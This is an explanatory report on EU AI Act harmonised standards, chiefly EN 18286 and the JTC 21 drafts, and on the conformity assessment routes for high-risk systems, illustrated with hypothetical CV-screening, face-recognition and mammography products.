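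EN 18286 mainly offers a way to comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announces that the standard "changes everything". The standard does not supply the means of meeting Articles 9 to 15, which cover matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Under the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the provider has to choose a method for each of those requirements: a cited harmonised standard, a common specification issued by the Commission, some other standard, or its own solution. A provider who chooses either of the last two must justify the choice and produce objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. Until the Commission cites more standards or issues common specifications, Brenmark will have to do this for every requirement in Articles 9 to 15.

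The draft defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, also includes customers' expectations. A hiring tool that rejects everyone over 55 is therefore of poor quality under the draft's definition, even if the employer using it is satisfied.

Much of the draft concerns responsibilities. Top management must adopt a quality policy, provide the resources, and assign one specific role to oversee risk management and approve the measures that reduce risk. Brenmark may outsource the work but remains responsible for it. It also needs access to people who understand the legal requirements on fundamental rights, which at a firm of forty may mean hiring a consultant. The documentation must be suitable for auditors, and each version of the tool must be traceable to its own test records and instructions. The draft also contains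 procedures for suppliers, changes to the product, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and breaches of the requirements.

The draft's clauses on testing come closest to filling the gaps in the law. Brenmark must turn its legal duties into requirements for the tool that are complete, unambiguous and verifiable. It must then write test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, but the draft lets Brenmark choose the limits. For example, Brenmark could decide that equally qualified applicants over 55 may score at most two points lower on average than younger ones, test the tool, find a gap of four points, and send the tool back to the developers. An auditor can check every step. But if Brenmark had set the limit at five points, the tool would have passed, and the auditor would have found the same procedures in good order.

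In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. In an example very close to Brenmark's case, the draft calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential" when a provider develops AI to recruit or manage workers. But the clause it illustrates says only that the provider "should consider" consulting interested parties, so Brenmark could consider it, decide against it, and still conform. The clauses on environmental impact are also recommendations, so the draft brings back both subjects from the expert group's Guidelines only as advice.

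The published standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems and is not specific to any sector. Its stated scope covers defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, while the draft's scope also included improving one.

EN 18286 fits awkwardly into a procedure designed for products. Under the Commission's checklist, a standard should set requirements for a product's properties, not for a company's competence or resources. The draft has one clause on competence and another on resources, as any standard for Article 17 probably must. The recitals of the Commission's 2025 request also describe the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The Commission nevertheless treats Article 17 as something a standard can cover. It considered the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for that article, but rejected it because that standard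 uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall purpose.

### The drafts still in progress

JTC 21 had 18 published standards and 35 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Many of these are reports or guidance that will never give a presumption of conformity. The following drafts matter most for high-risk systems. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

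| Draft | Subject | Main article | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Public enquiry opened October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development, July 2026 |
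| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Slovenian edition of the draft dated July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) gives the date for the bias draft. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists the Slovenian edition of the cybersecurity draft.

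None of the main drafts on the Luxembourg list is a general standard for accuracy and robustness. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 referred readers to prEN 18229-2 for help with testing accuracy, but by July 2026 that was the number of the standard on transparency. The only draft on accuracy covers computer vision, so it is no use to a firm whose software reads job applicants' CVs.

EN 18286 took a year from public enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the bias standard in October 2027, two months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, and any draft that enters its enquiry after December 2026 would be cited too late for that date. The members' vote on the bias standard would fall in June 2027, after the Commission's request has expired. Since a harmonised standard must be based on a request, the Commission would probably have to extend this one or issue another.

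### Shortcuts and substitutes

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which supervise the committees, adopted exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. If members vote in favour at the enquiry stage, a standard can now go to publication without a separate formal vote.

The drawback of skipping the formal vote is that members approve a text that may still change. Comments from an enquiry can lead to substantial revisions, and the formal vote is the members' chance to reject the result. Without it, a consumer group that persuaded its national body to support a draft loses that safeguard if the committee later weakens the clause the group cared about. But the formal vote never allowed anyone to improve the text, and long procedures also burden small organisations. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission names the length of the process and the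 expense of taking part for so long among the main difficulties of consumer, environmental and labour groups. Skipping the vote seems defensible for logging, where a late change is likely to be technical, but less so for bias, where changing one threshold could change who gets an interview. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote.

Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request, or deal insufficiently with fundamental rights. It may do so only if no harmonised standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but they are somewhat less voluntary, because a provider who does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a harmonised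 standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the common specifications.

The deadlines passed in 2025, but in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications. It valued the consensus among industry and society behind standards, and preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance might help Brenmark understand the law, but it gives no presumption of conformity. If the Commission waits for an inadequate standard before it starts drafting common specifications, the work could also easily run past December 2027.

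The Act offers a few other ways to obtain a presumption, each for a single requirement. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data that reflect the setting of its intended use is presumed to meet the requirement that data suit that setting. Brenmark benefits from this if it trains and tests its model on Flemish applications and sells it only in Flanders, although the presumption adds little to the requirement itself. A certificate or statement of conformity under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme gives a presumption for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate or statement covers that part.

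Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products, can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirement. The product and the manufacturer's procedures must meet that law's essential requirements, and the declaration of conformity must show the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This avoids assessing the same security measures twice. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover accuracy or robustness, and it generally does not cover software that customers use only as a cloud service. Brenmark's tool may well be such software. Standards for the Act are also at an early stage. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

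In October 2026, the Commission proposed changing the standardisation system as a whole. The proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and allow wider use of technical specifications from other organisations. Companies could also use interim results to support their claims of conformity, which would help Brenmark if it applied now. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes openness in information technology. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

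The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years to produce a whole set of standards in a new field. They needed about three years and five months to get the first one cited, which was later than the Commission's timetable but faster than the six-year average.

### Why AI is hard to standardise

Committees usually standardise methods that laboratories already use. Helmet makers were testing helmets by dropping them onto anvils long before the EU wrote its rules, so the debate was about impact speeds and limits. For AI, the methods are still being developed. The Luxembourg data sheet lists unfinished international standards on testing AI, evaluating software that processes language, and measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems. Brenmark's tool involves all of these. JTC 21 therefore has to write requirements that depend on tests other experts are still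 developing.

The texts must also cover very different products. The draft of EN 18286 uses examples from fall detectors and recruitment, and the standard also applies to border control software. No single limit could suit them all, so a standard for all sectors tends to require the provider to set its own. This may explain why the level of detail was among the main problems the Commission found in its 2025 review. The committee could write separate standards for recruitment, exams, credit and so on, each with its own figures, but it has struggled to finish even the general ones on time. The computer vision draft covers a specific technology, which makes testing easier but does not settle how many errors are acceptable in a given use.

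Fundamental rights are the most difficult subject. The draft defines risk as engineers usually do, by combining a harm's probability and severity. Doctors can estimate both for a head injury, but for rights the draft lists factors to consider: the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. Under the draft, severity need not be a number. Two careful providers could work through this list and reach opposite conclusions about the same four-point gap.

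The suggested ways of verifying that a provider has controlled risks to rights include consulting the people affected or organisations that represent them, reviews by independent experts from several fields, trials in real conditions, and consulting the bodies that enforce rights. These methods are sensible, but they too differ from a laboratory test because they produce opinions. A second panel of experts may not agree with the first, whereas a second laboratory should get roughly the same 212 g from the same helmet.

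Discrimination law relies on judgment as well. Napolitano describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm for delivering job advertisements was discriminatory, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Both acted after an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness had shown a striking gender gap in who saw the advertisements. Both bodies could examine one company's system after it had affected people, whereas a standard on bias has to set criteria for providers in advance, for systems its drafters have never seen.

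Standards are still useful. A committee can specify well enough what a log should record, how to document a dataset, or how to report error rates separately for men and women. An authority could then compare Brenmark's tool with a competitor's, even if neither had to reach a particular score. Standards are hardest to write where setting a technical limit also means deciding how much unfairness people must accept.

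### Who writes the standards

Many people would rather not leave such decisions to a private committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standardisation and that the process lacks openness and accountability. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group wanted the Commission to treat the committee much as it treats its own expert groups, by publishing the experts' affiliations, making consultants name their clients, opening up minutes and working documents, and balancing the interests represented.

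The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This figure comes from a questionnaire that a task group of the committee sent out in March 2025, and it is weak evidence against the charge of domination. The results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission acknowledged that it has no official statistics and that the membership list gives no professional affiliations. The "independents" might include the consultants whose clients the complainant wants to know about. This majority of experts also may not account for most of the working hours, since a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting.

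There are nonetheless signs that other groups have real influence. EU law recognises a role in standardisation for four organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, and the Commission funds them. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The environmental organisation, ECOS, mostly follows the work from a distance. The trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. Their EU grant averages €366,000 a year and covers all their standardisation work, not just AI.

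The Commission also defended the presence of industry on the grounds that companies know how the systems work and will be the main users of the standards. It argued that applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers altogether. This is a fair objection to copying those rules in full, but not to the more modest demand that experts disclose who pays them, since they could do so and keep their seats.

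Participants do not currently have to disclose their involvement or their employer. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also forbids them to reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, when they use information from outside the official minutes, unless those people consent. Working documents stay within the organisations. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to inform outsiders, says that ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public, through a website, a LinkedIn group and this newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. They also pointed to the public enquiry, which lets outsiders read the whole draft, but usually after the main choices have been made. It does not show which alternatives the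 committee rejected or who opposed them.

People who want to read a finished standard normally have to buy it, because CEN and CENELEC finance themselves partly through sales by their national members. EN 18286, for example, is sold as a PDF. For Brenmark the price is a minor business expense, but a rejected applicant might reasonably ask why she should pay to read rules that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that the 2024 judgment obliges it to disclose cited standards, which have included EN 18286 since October. It does not accept that it must disclose drafts, minutes and agendas. It argues that these have no legal effect before citation, so there can be no overriding public interest in disclosing them, and that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

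The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did not accept that the court had settled this. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the judgment left open whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Two days later she made the request public in *Commission asked to enhance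 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions are not binding. In its February reply, the Commission had called the standards bodies' rules of procedure an internal matter, and said that any disclosure of who sits on their committees would first require a study of the effect on their business model.

This secrecy matters more when the committee writing a standard makes the sensitive choices. EN 18286 leaves those choices to the provider, so it matters less who wrote it. But if the bias standard fixes the largest acceptable gap between older and younger applicants, a private committee will have made a decision about discrimination that applicants cannot trace to anyone. If the standard sets no limit, Brenmark will make that decision, and an authority will presume that the result is lawful.

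## The conformity assessment procedures, step by step

Harmonised standards help determine who checks a high-risk AI system and what the checker looks for. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a firm that sells face recognition may assess its own product if it has followed the relevant standards; otherwise, it needs a notified body. Brenmark will assess its own CV-screening tool in either case.

### Which procedure applies

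A provider can find its procedure by answering four questions in order. The answers below combine the text of *Article 43*, from the European Commission's online edition of the Act, with the changes the AI Omnibus made in July 2026.

1. Is the system a product, or the safety component of a product, under a law in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts? The provider follows the procedure in that law, with additions from the AI Act, even if the system's use also appears in Annex III.
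2. Does it belong to a product in Section B, such as a car or, since July 2026, a machine? The AI Act prescribes no procedure, and the product's own law governs the assessment.
3. Does its use appear in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which run from critical infrastructure to the administration of justice? The provider uses internal control under Annex VI.
4. Is it a biometric system under point 1 of Annex III? The provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, for the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2. Otherwise it needs a notified body, which follows Annex VII.

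The rule on overlaps in the first question is new. Annex III lists software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and such software can also be a medical device. Under the AI Act's own procedure, the provider would assess it without a notified body, but medical device law will often require one.

Article 43 also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security or to people's lives, Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority authorise a system's use for a limited time before the provider has finished the assessment.

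### Internal control: the CV-screening tool

Annex VI is only four sentences long. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. The provider also examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements of Section 2. It then verifies that how it designed and developed the system, and how it will monitor it after sale, match the documentation.

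The first check is the easiest for Brenmark. Article 17 lists thirteen elements, from design procedures to incident reports, and Brenmark can go through them one by one. If it has followed EN 18286, authorities will presume that it meets the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers.

The second check takes most of the work. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), advises providers to gather all the documentation, make sure it covers each of Articles 8 to 15, and choose a suitable method for each requirement, such as a document review, a trial or a test. To test logging, Brenmark could score a test CV and see whether the right entry appears in the log. To test accuracy, it could run the model on applications held back from training and compare the result with the threshold it set in advance. Human oversight is harder to check, but Brenmark might plant an obvious mistake in a ranking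 and see whether recruiters catch it.

The third check compares the paperwork with what people at the firm do. If the documentation states that two engineers approve each new version, someone checks the release records to see whether they did. If Brenmark promises to collect score data from employers every quarter, someone checks that the employers have agreed to provide it.

A provider can complete these steps without being conscientious. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns the requirements into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place. Brenmark could truthfully answer yes even if its system were poor. Annex VI also does not prevent the engineers who built the model from assessing it. AESIA recommends that the people who do the third check have the right qualifications and know the system, which at a firm of forty probably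 means the same engineers.

According to AESIA, the assessment counts as passed once the provider has completed the three checks. Nobody issues a certificate. The provider must document the checks, but it has to show the record only to a market surveillance authority that requests it.

### The declaration, the CE mark and registration

After the assessment, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity. Article 47 requires the declaration to be machine-readable and signed on paper or electronically, and the provider must keep it for ten years and give authorities a copy on request, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity* sets out. The declaration names the system and the provider, lists the standards the provider relied on, and states that the system meets the requirements. By drawing it up, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance, whichever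 procedure it used. A firm with a notified body's certificate is therefore as responsible for its product as Brenmark is.

The provider then adds the CE mark. Article 48, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, allows a digital mark for software if users can easily reach the mark through the interface or a machine-readable code. Brenmark could put it on the login page. A physical product that contains AI carries a physical mark, and the manufacturer may add a digital one. If another EU law also requires a CE mark, the same mark indicates that the product meets that law too.

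If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. Brenmark's mark will have no number, so an employer who knows this rule can tell that no notified body took part. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the mark does not protect the provider from claims over a defective product.

Before selling an Annex III system, the provider must also register itself and the system in an EU database under Article 49. The entry describes the system's intended purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works. It includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant cannot see Brenmark's technical documentation, but she can read the entry online if she knows which tool the employer used. Providers register systems for law enforcement, migration and border control in a section that the public cannot see, and they register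 critical infrastructure systems nationally. Providers need not register AI that is high-risk only because it belongs to an Annex I product.

### Assessment by a notified body: a face recognition system

Suppose a firm in Lyon sells software that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans, and that data protection law permits this use. The software is a remote biometric identification system, which the AI Act defines as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. AESIA illustrates the biometric procedure with a system that records attendance at work. That system fits the definition if cameras recognise employees as they walk past, but probably not if each employee must stand at a terminal to clock in.

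At present the Lyon firm would need a notified body. The choice of procedure depends on standards for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, and the only standard the Commission has cited, EN 18286, concerns Article 17, which is in Section 3. If the Commission cites standards for the Section 2 requirements and the firm applies them in full, it may assess the software without a notified body. If it applies only part of a standard, it still needs one. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the firm needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

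The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* begins with two applications. The first is for the quality management system and includes the firm's written procedures and a list of every AI system they cover, with the technical documentation for each. The second is for the technical documentation of the face recognition software. With each, the firm declares in writing that it has not filed the same application with another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and choose the most lenient.

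The notified body first decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17, and gives reasons. It then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the data the firm used to train, validate and test the software, if necessary through a remote connection.

Suppose the firm's test photographs show mostly adults under 40. The notified body can ask for further evidence or tell the firm to run more tests, for example on older faces. If it is not satisfied with the firm's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can demand access to the model, including its parameters, only after exhausting all other reasonable means of verifying conformity, and it must give reasons for the request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

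This order of access is reasonable for most questions about performance. A tester who wants to know how often the software confuses two people can feed it photographs and count the mistakes without seeing the model's parameters. The order works less well for faults that nobody thinks to test for, such as the software ignoring anyone who wears a cap with a certain pattern. Access to the model might help find such a fault, but the notified body would need some reason to suspect it before it could ask for access.

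If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system, gives the conclusions and states any conditions. If not, the body refuses the certificate and explains why in detail. If the training data is the problem, the provider must retrain the model before applying again. AESIA adds that a provider can appeal, but cannot resubmit the same system with the same documentation.

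After issuing the certificate, the notified body periodically audits the firm to see whether staff still follow the approved procedures. It also visits the premises where they develop and test the software, and may test the software again. Annex VII does not specify how often these checks must take place. For medical devices, according to AESIA, notified bodies audit firms yearly, make unannounced visits, and review the certification every five years.

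A draft standard, prEN 18285, is meant to make these assessments consistent. According to the German electrotechnical association VDE, the draft sets out the phases of an assessment, the kinds of evidence for each requirement, and the roles of the provider and the notified body. Without the standard, two notified bodies could ask the Lyon firm for different evidence.

The procedure may take a long time. According to AESIA, assessing a medical device in Spain has taken 6 to 12 months on average, and recently up to 18. If biometric systems took as long, a firm that wanted its certificate by 2 December 2027 would have to apply by June 2027 for a 6-month assessment, or by June 2026 for an 18-month one.

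The Lyon firm can choose any notified body designated for such systems, unless it makes the software for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. In that case, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. According to AESIA, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes that role for EU institutions. This keeps sensitive police systems away from private assessors. But if the software later leads to a wrongful arrest, the authority that approved it may also be the one that investigates.

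### When the AI Office is responsible

The AI Omnibus created another arrangement for some systems supervised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI. The Office supervises AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose AI model, or on one from the same corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment before sale, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment.

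EU legislators require the Commission to entrust the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, rather than to the Office. The Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs badly. The provider applies to the Commission but pays the notified body directly.

Few systems are likely to go through this procedure. The AI Office is not responsible for Annex I products, even those built on a provider's own model, and providers assess most Annex III systems themselves. That leaves mainly biometric systems whose providers have not fully applied standards. One example would be software that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces, built by a company on its own general-purpose model. If the same company sold a CV-screening tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the company would assess it alone, as Brenmark does.

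The arrangement addresses one common criticism. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars object to leaving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Under the ordinary Annex VII procedure, the provider chooses and pays its notified body. Under Article 75(1e), the provider still pays, but the Commission appears to choose the body.

### The sectoral procedure: software that reads mammograms

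The third case is a firm that sells software that marks possible tumours on mammograms. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Suppose this software is in class IIb. A notified body must then assess it under that regulation, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

The firm starts with the medical procedure. Jacobs and colleagues map two options for a class IIb device. Under Annex IX of the Medical Devices Regulation, the notified body assesses the firm's quality management system and technical documentation. Alternatively, it examines a representative version of the device under Annex X and then verifies under Annex XI that the firm's products conform to that version.

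Whichever option the firm chooses, Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds the requirements of Section 2 and the quality management system under Article 17 to the assessment. Most of Annex VII also applies, including the notified body's powers to demand data, tests and, as a last resort, the model. A medical assessment might focus on whether the software finds enough tumours to justify its false alarms. The notified body must now also check, for example, whether the training images represent the women hospitals will screen, and it can require the firm to retrain the model if they do not.

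The firm can add the Article 17 requirements to its existing quality management system for medical devices. It can also keep its notified body if the body's designation under the medical rules included a check of certain requirements on independence and competence. The notified body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The notified body issues a certificate under the medical rules, and the firm affixes a single CE mark for both laws, followed by the body's number.

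These rules may become lighter before they apply in August 2028. The AI Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a requirement of the AI Act. In those cases, the Commission can limit that requirement. This could spare the mammography firm from documenting the same risk twice, but that depends on whether a rule on clinical evidence, for example, protects patients from biased data as well as Article 10 does.

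Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. AESIA gives the example of toys. A manufacturer of toys with high-risk AI can do this only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements of Section 2. Until these exist, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

### What the mapping found, and what the Omnibus fixed

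The medical procedure is close to Annex VII, but many product laws use different procedures. Jacobs and colleagues listed 31 procedures from the AI Act, the product laws and the EU's general template, and matched them with the product categories in each law. The template has eight basic modules, A to H, with variants. Annex VII largely mirrors one variant, H1, in which a notified body assesses both the manufacturer's quality management and the product's design. Only a few of the laws in Section A, such as those on lifts and cableways, offer H1.

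Under the law on protective equipment, a notified body examines a specimen of a bicycle helmet (Module B), and the manufacturer then ensures that its production matches the specimen (Module C). Nobody has to audit the company's quality management system. This works for foam and plastic, since a helmet that absorbs a blow today will still do so next month. But if the helmet contains AI that detects a fall and inflates an airbag, the manufacturer may update the software, or the AI may behave in ways that a single examination did not reveal. Jacobs and colleagues therefore argue that an assessment of AI is inconclusive unless it continues over time and covers how the organisation deals with changes and unforeseen events.

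The original Article 43(3) did not ensure this, because it added an examination of the AI system's technical documentation to every sectoral procedure but no audit of the organisation. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have added the audit but deleted the examination. Module H, which is available for some boats and radio equipment, relies on quality assurance alone, so a notified body using it could then have approved a product without assessing its AI. Jacobs and colleagues criticised both versions and called for a mandatory assessment of both the organisation and the system. Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the Official Journal published a text that requires both.

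| Version of Article 43(3) | Assessment of the organisation | Assessment of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | Only if the product law requires it | Yes |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Yes | Only if the product law requires it |
| AI Omnibus as adopted, July 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The adopted text also includes the part of Annex VII on periodic audits, which meets the demand for continued surveillance. For the airbag helmet, a notified body will have to audit the manufacturer as well as examine the specimen. The text is unclear about who assesses the quality management system of a toy manufacturer that avoids a notified body by following standards. The assessment is still required, but the parts of Annex VII that the text refers to are written for a notified body. The manufacturer will presumably carry out the assessment alone.

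Jacobs and colleagues object to basing an AI component's risk class on older product laws, and their objection still holds. According to recital 64 of the AI Act, AI can bring risks that these laws do not address. Yet if a manufacturer adds AI to a product that it has always assessed without a third party, the product usually stays outside the high-risk class, no matter how much danger the AI adds.

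The new text supports Jacobs and colleagues on one point of classification. Read literally, Article 6(1) might exclude from the high-risk category any product whose manufacturer can avoid a notified body by following standards, since the law does not strictly require an outside assessment. They argued that such products must be high-risk, because otherwise there would be no reason for Article 43(3) to regulate the manufacturer's choice. Under the adopted version, high-risk classification does not take this choice away, which makes sense only if the products can be high-risk.

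Jacobs and colleagues consider the gap for custom-made medical devices especially serious. The Medical Devices Regulation exempts these devices from third-party assessment, except for class III implants. AI in any other custom-made device is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if a wrong result could kill the patient. The manufacturer avoids both the notified body and the AI Act's requirements on data, oversight and accuracy. They give the example of custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. They think the legislators probably did not intend the exemption and call for an urgent correction, which the Omnibus did not make.

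The gap may be small for now. A custom-made device is made for a particular patient on a written prescription, so software that a hospital uses on everyone with a certain disease does not qualify. The gap would grow if doctors began to prescribe models trained for individual patients, the kind of personalised medicine Jacobs and colleagues have in mind. One more sentence in Article 6 would close it.

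The mapping is out of date on machinery. Jacobs and colleagues cited the Machinery Regulation as a partial remedy for the classification problem, because it requires a notified body for machine-learning components that keep evolving and ensure safety functions. Machinery has since moved to Section B of Annex I, so the improved Article 43(3) does not apply to it. The Omnibus has the Commission add the corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation's annex on health and safety, but does not change that law's assessment procedures, one of which combines Modules B and C, as for the helmet. Unless the Commission prevents it, a notified body could approve a machine with AI without ever auditing the manufacturer, the weakness that the Omnibus removed for lifts and medical devices.

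### Should providers assess themselves?

Under the AI Act, the provider alone assesses high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. In most EU product law, self-assessment is for low-risk products such as ordinary sunglasses.

In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators explain that they limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase" because the risks of these systems differ in nature from the product safety risks that professional certifiers have experience with. The capacity of notified bodies is a related concern. If they take up to 18 months over medical devices, which they have assessed for decades, they would probably be slow to assess exam software and credit scoring as well. Brenmark, unlike a larger competitor, might run out of money while it waited.

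Another argument for self-assessment is that a notified body would have little to measure the tool against. Neither the Act nor any cited standard limits the gap between older and younger applicants. A notified body could tell Brenmark that a four-point gap is too large, but this would be an opinion from people who know the software less well than Brenmark's engineers.

The Act's treatment of biometrics undermines this argument. For face recognition, the lack of standards is what makes a notified body compulsory. The reasoning must be that a provider should not be the only judge of its own work when there is no agreed standard, and this applies equally to recruitment. An outsider's view of the four-point gap would still be an opinion, but it would come from someone whose company does not depend on the launch. Even without a standard, the outsider would also notice plain errors, such as a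 test set that contains no applicants over 55.

A second objection concerns oversight after sale. Jacobs and colleagues observe that Annex VI requires only a single assessment of the quality management system and has no equivalent of the audits in Annex VII. Brenmark must keep monitoring its tool, but nobody comes to check that it does. Customers partly make up for this with helmets, since a cracked helmet is visible and its owner will complain. An applicant whom the software ranked 140th because of her age will probably never find out. Authorities that rely on complaints will hear least about systems whose harm is hardest to see, so a check before sale matters more for a CV tool than for many physical products.

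Under self-assessment, an authority can still ask a provider for its evidence and fine the company if it falls short. But if authorities rarely ask, a careless competitor saves the money that Brenmark spends on testing.

Brenmark cannot choose the Annex VII procedure to set itself apart. Article 43 prescribes internal control for recruitment tools, and under the Omnibus, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which member states can designate notified bodies. A private certifier could examine the tool, but its certificate would have no role under Article 43.

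The Commission can change this without a new law. Article 43(6) lets it extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other areas of Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It would also have to add those systems to the list for designation. A partial extension seems the most promising. For recruitment tools, the Commission could require a notified body to examine the test data and repeat the tests for bias, and leave the rest to the provider. That would cost Brenmark far less than a full assessment and cover the part where its judgment is least reliable.

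The Commission needs evidence on how well internal control works, but internal control produces no public results. A provider publishes a declaration that its tool conforms whether it assessed the tool well or badly. To distinguish good assessments from bad ones, market surveillance authorities would have to request the files of many providers, including some that nobody has complained about, and check whether the assessments are sound.

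## Notified bodies, accreditation and test facilities

Before a notified body can examine the Lyon firm's face recognition software, a notifying authority must establish that the body is competent to do so. Under the AI Act, notifying authorities are public bodies that assess applicants, designate those that qualify and monitor them afterwards. Every member state must have at least one. A notifying authority can leave much of the assessment of applicants to the national accreditation body, and accreditation bodies review one another's work through a European network.

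### From application to designation

Kaltenhof, a hypothetical testing company in Hamburg, has tested fingerprint locks for years and now wants to assess face recognition systems. It must apply to the notifying authority in the country where it is established. In Germany, this is probably the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. According to the Future of Life Institute, the government's draft law of February 2026 named it for the task.

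Under Article 29, Kaltenhof describes the assessments it wants to carry out and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is the usual way to prove competence but is not compulsory. A body without a certificate must instead supply all the documents the authority needs to verify and monitor its compliance (Article 29, in SpringLex's online copy of the Act).

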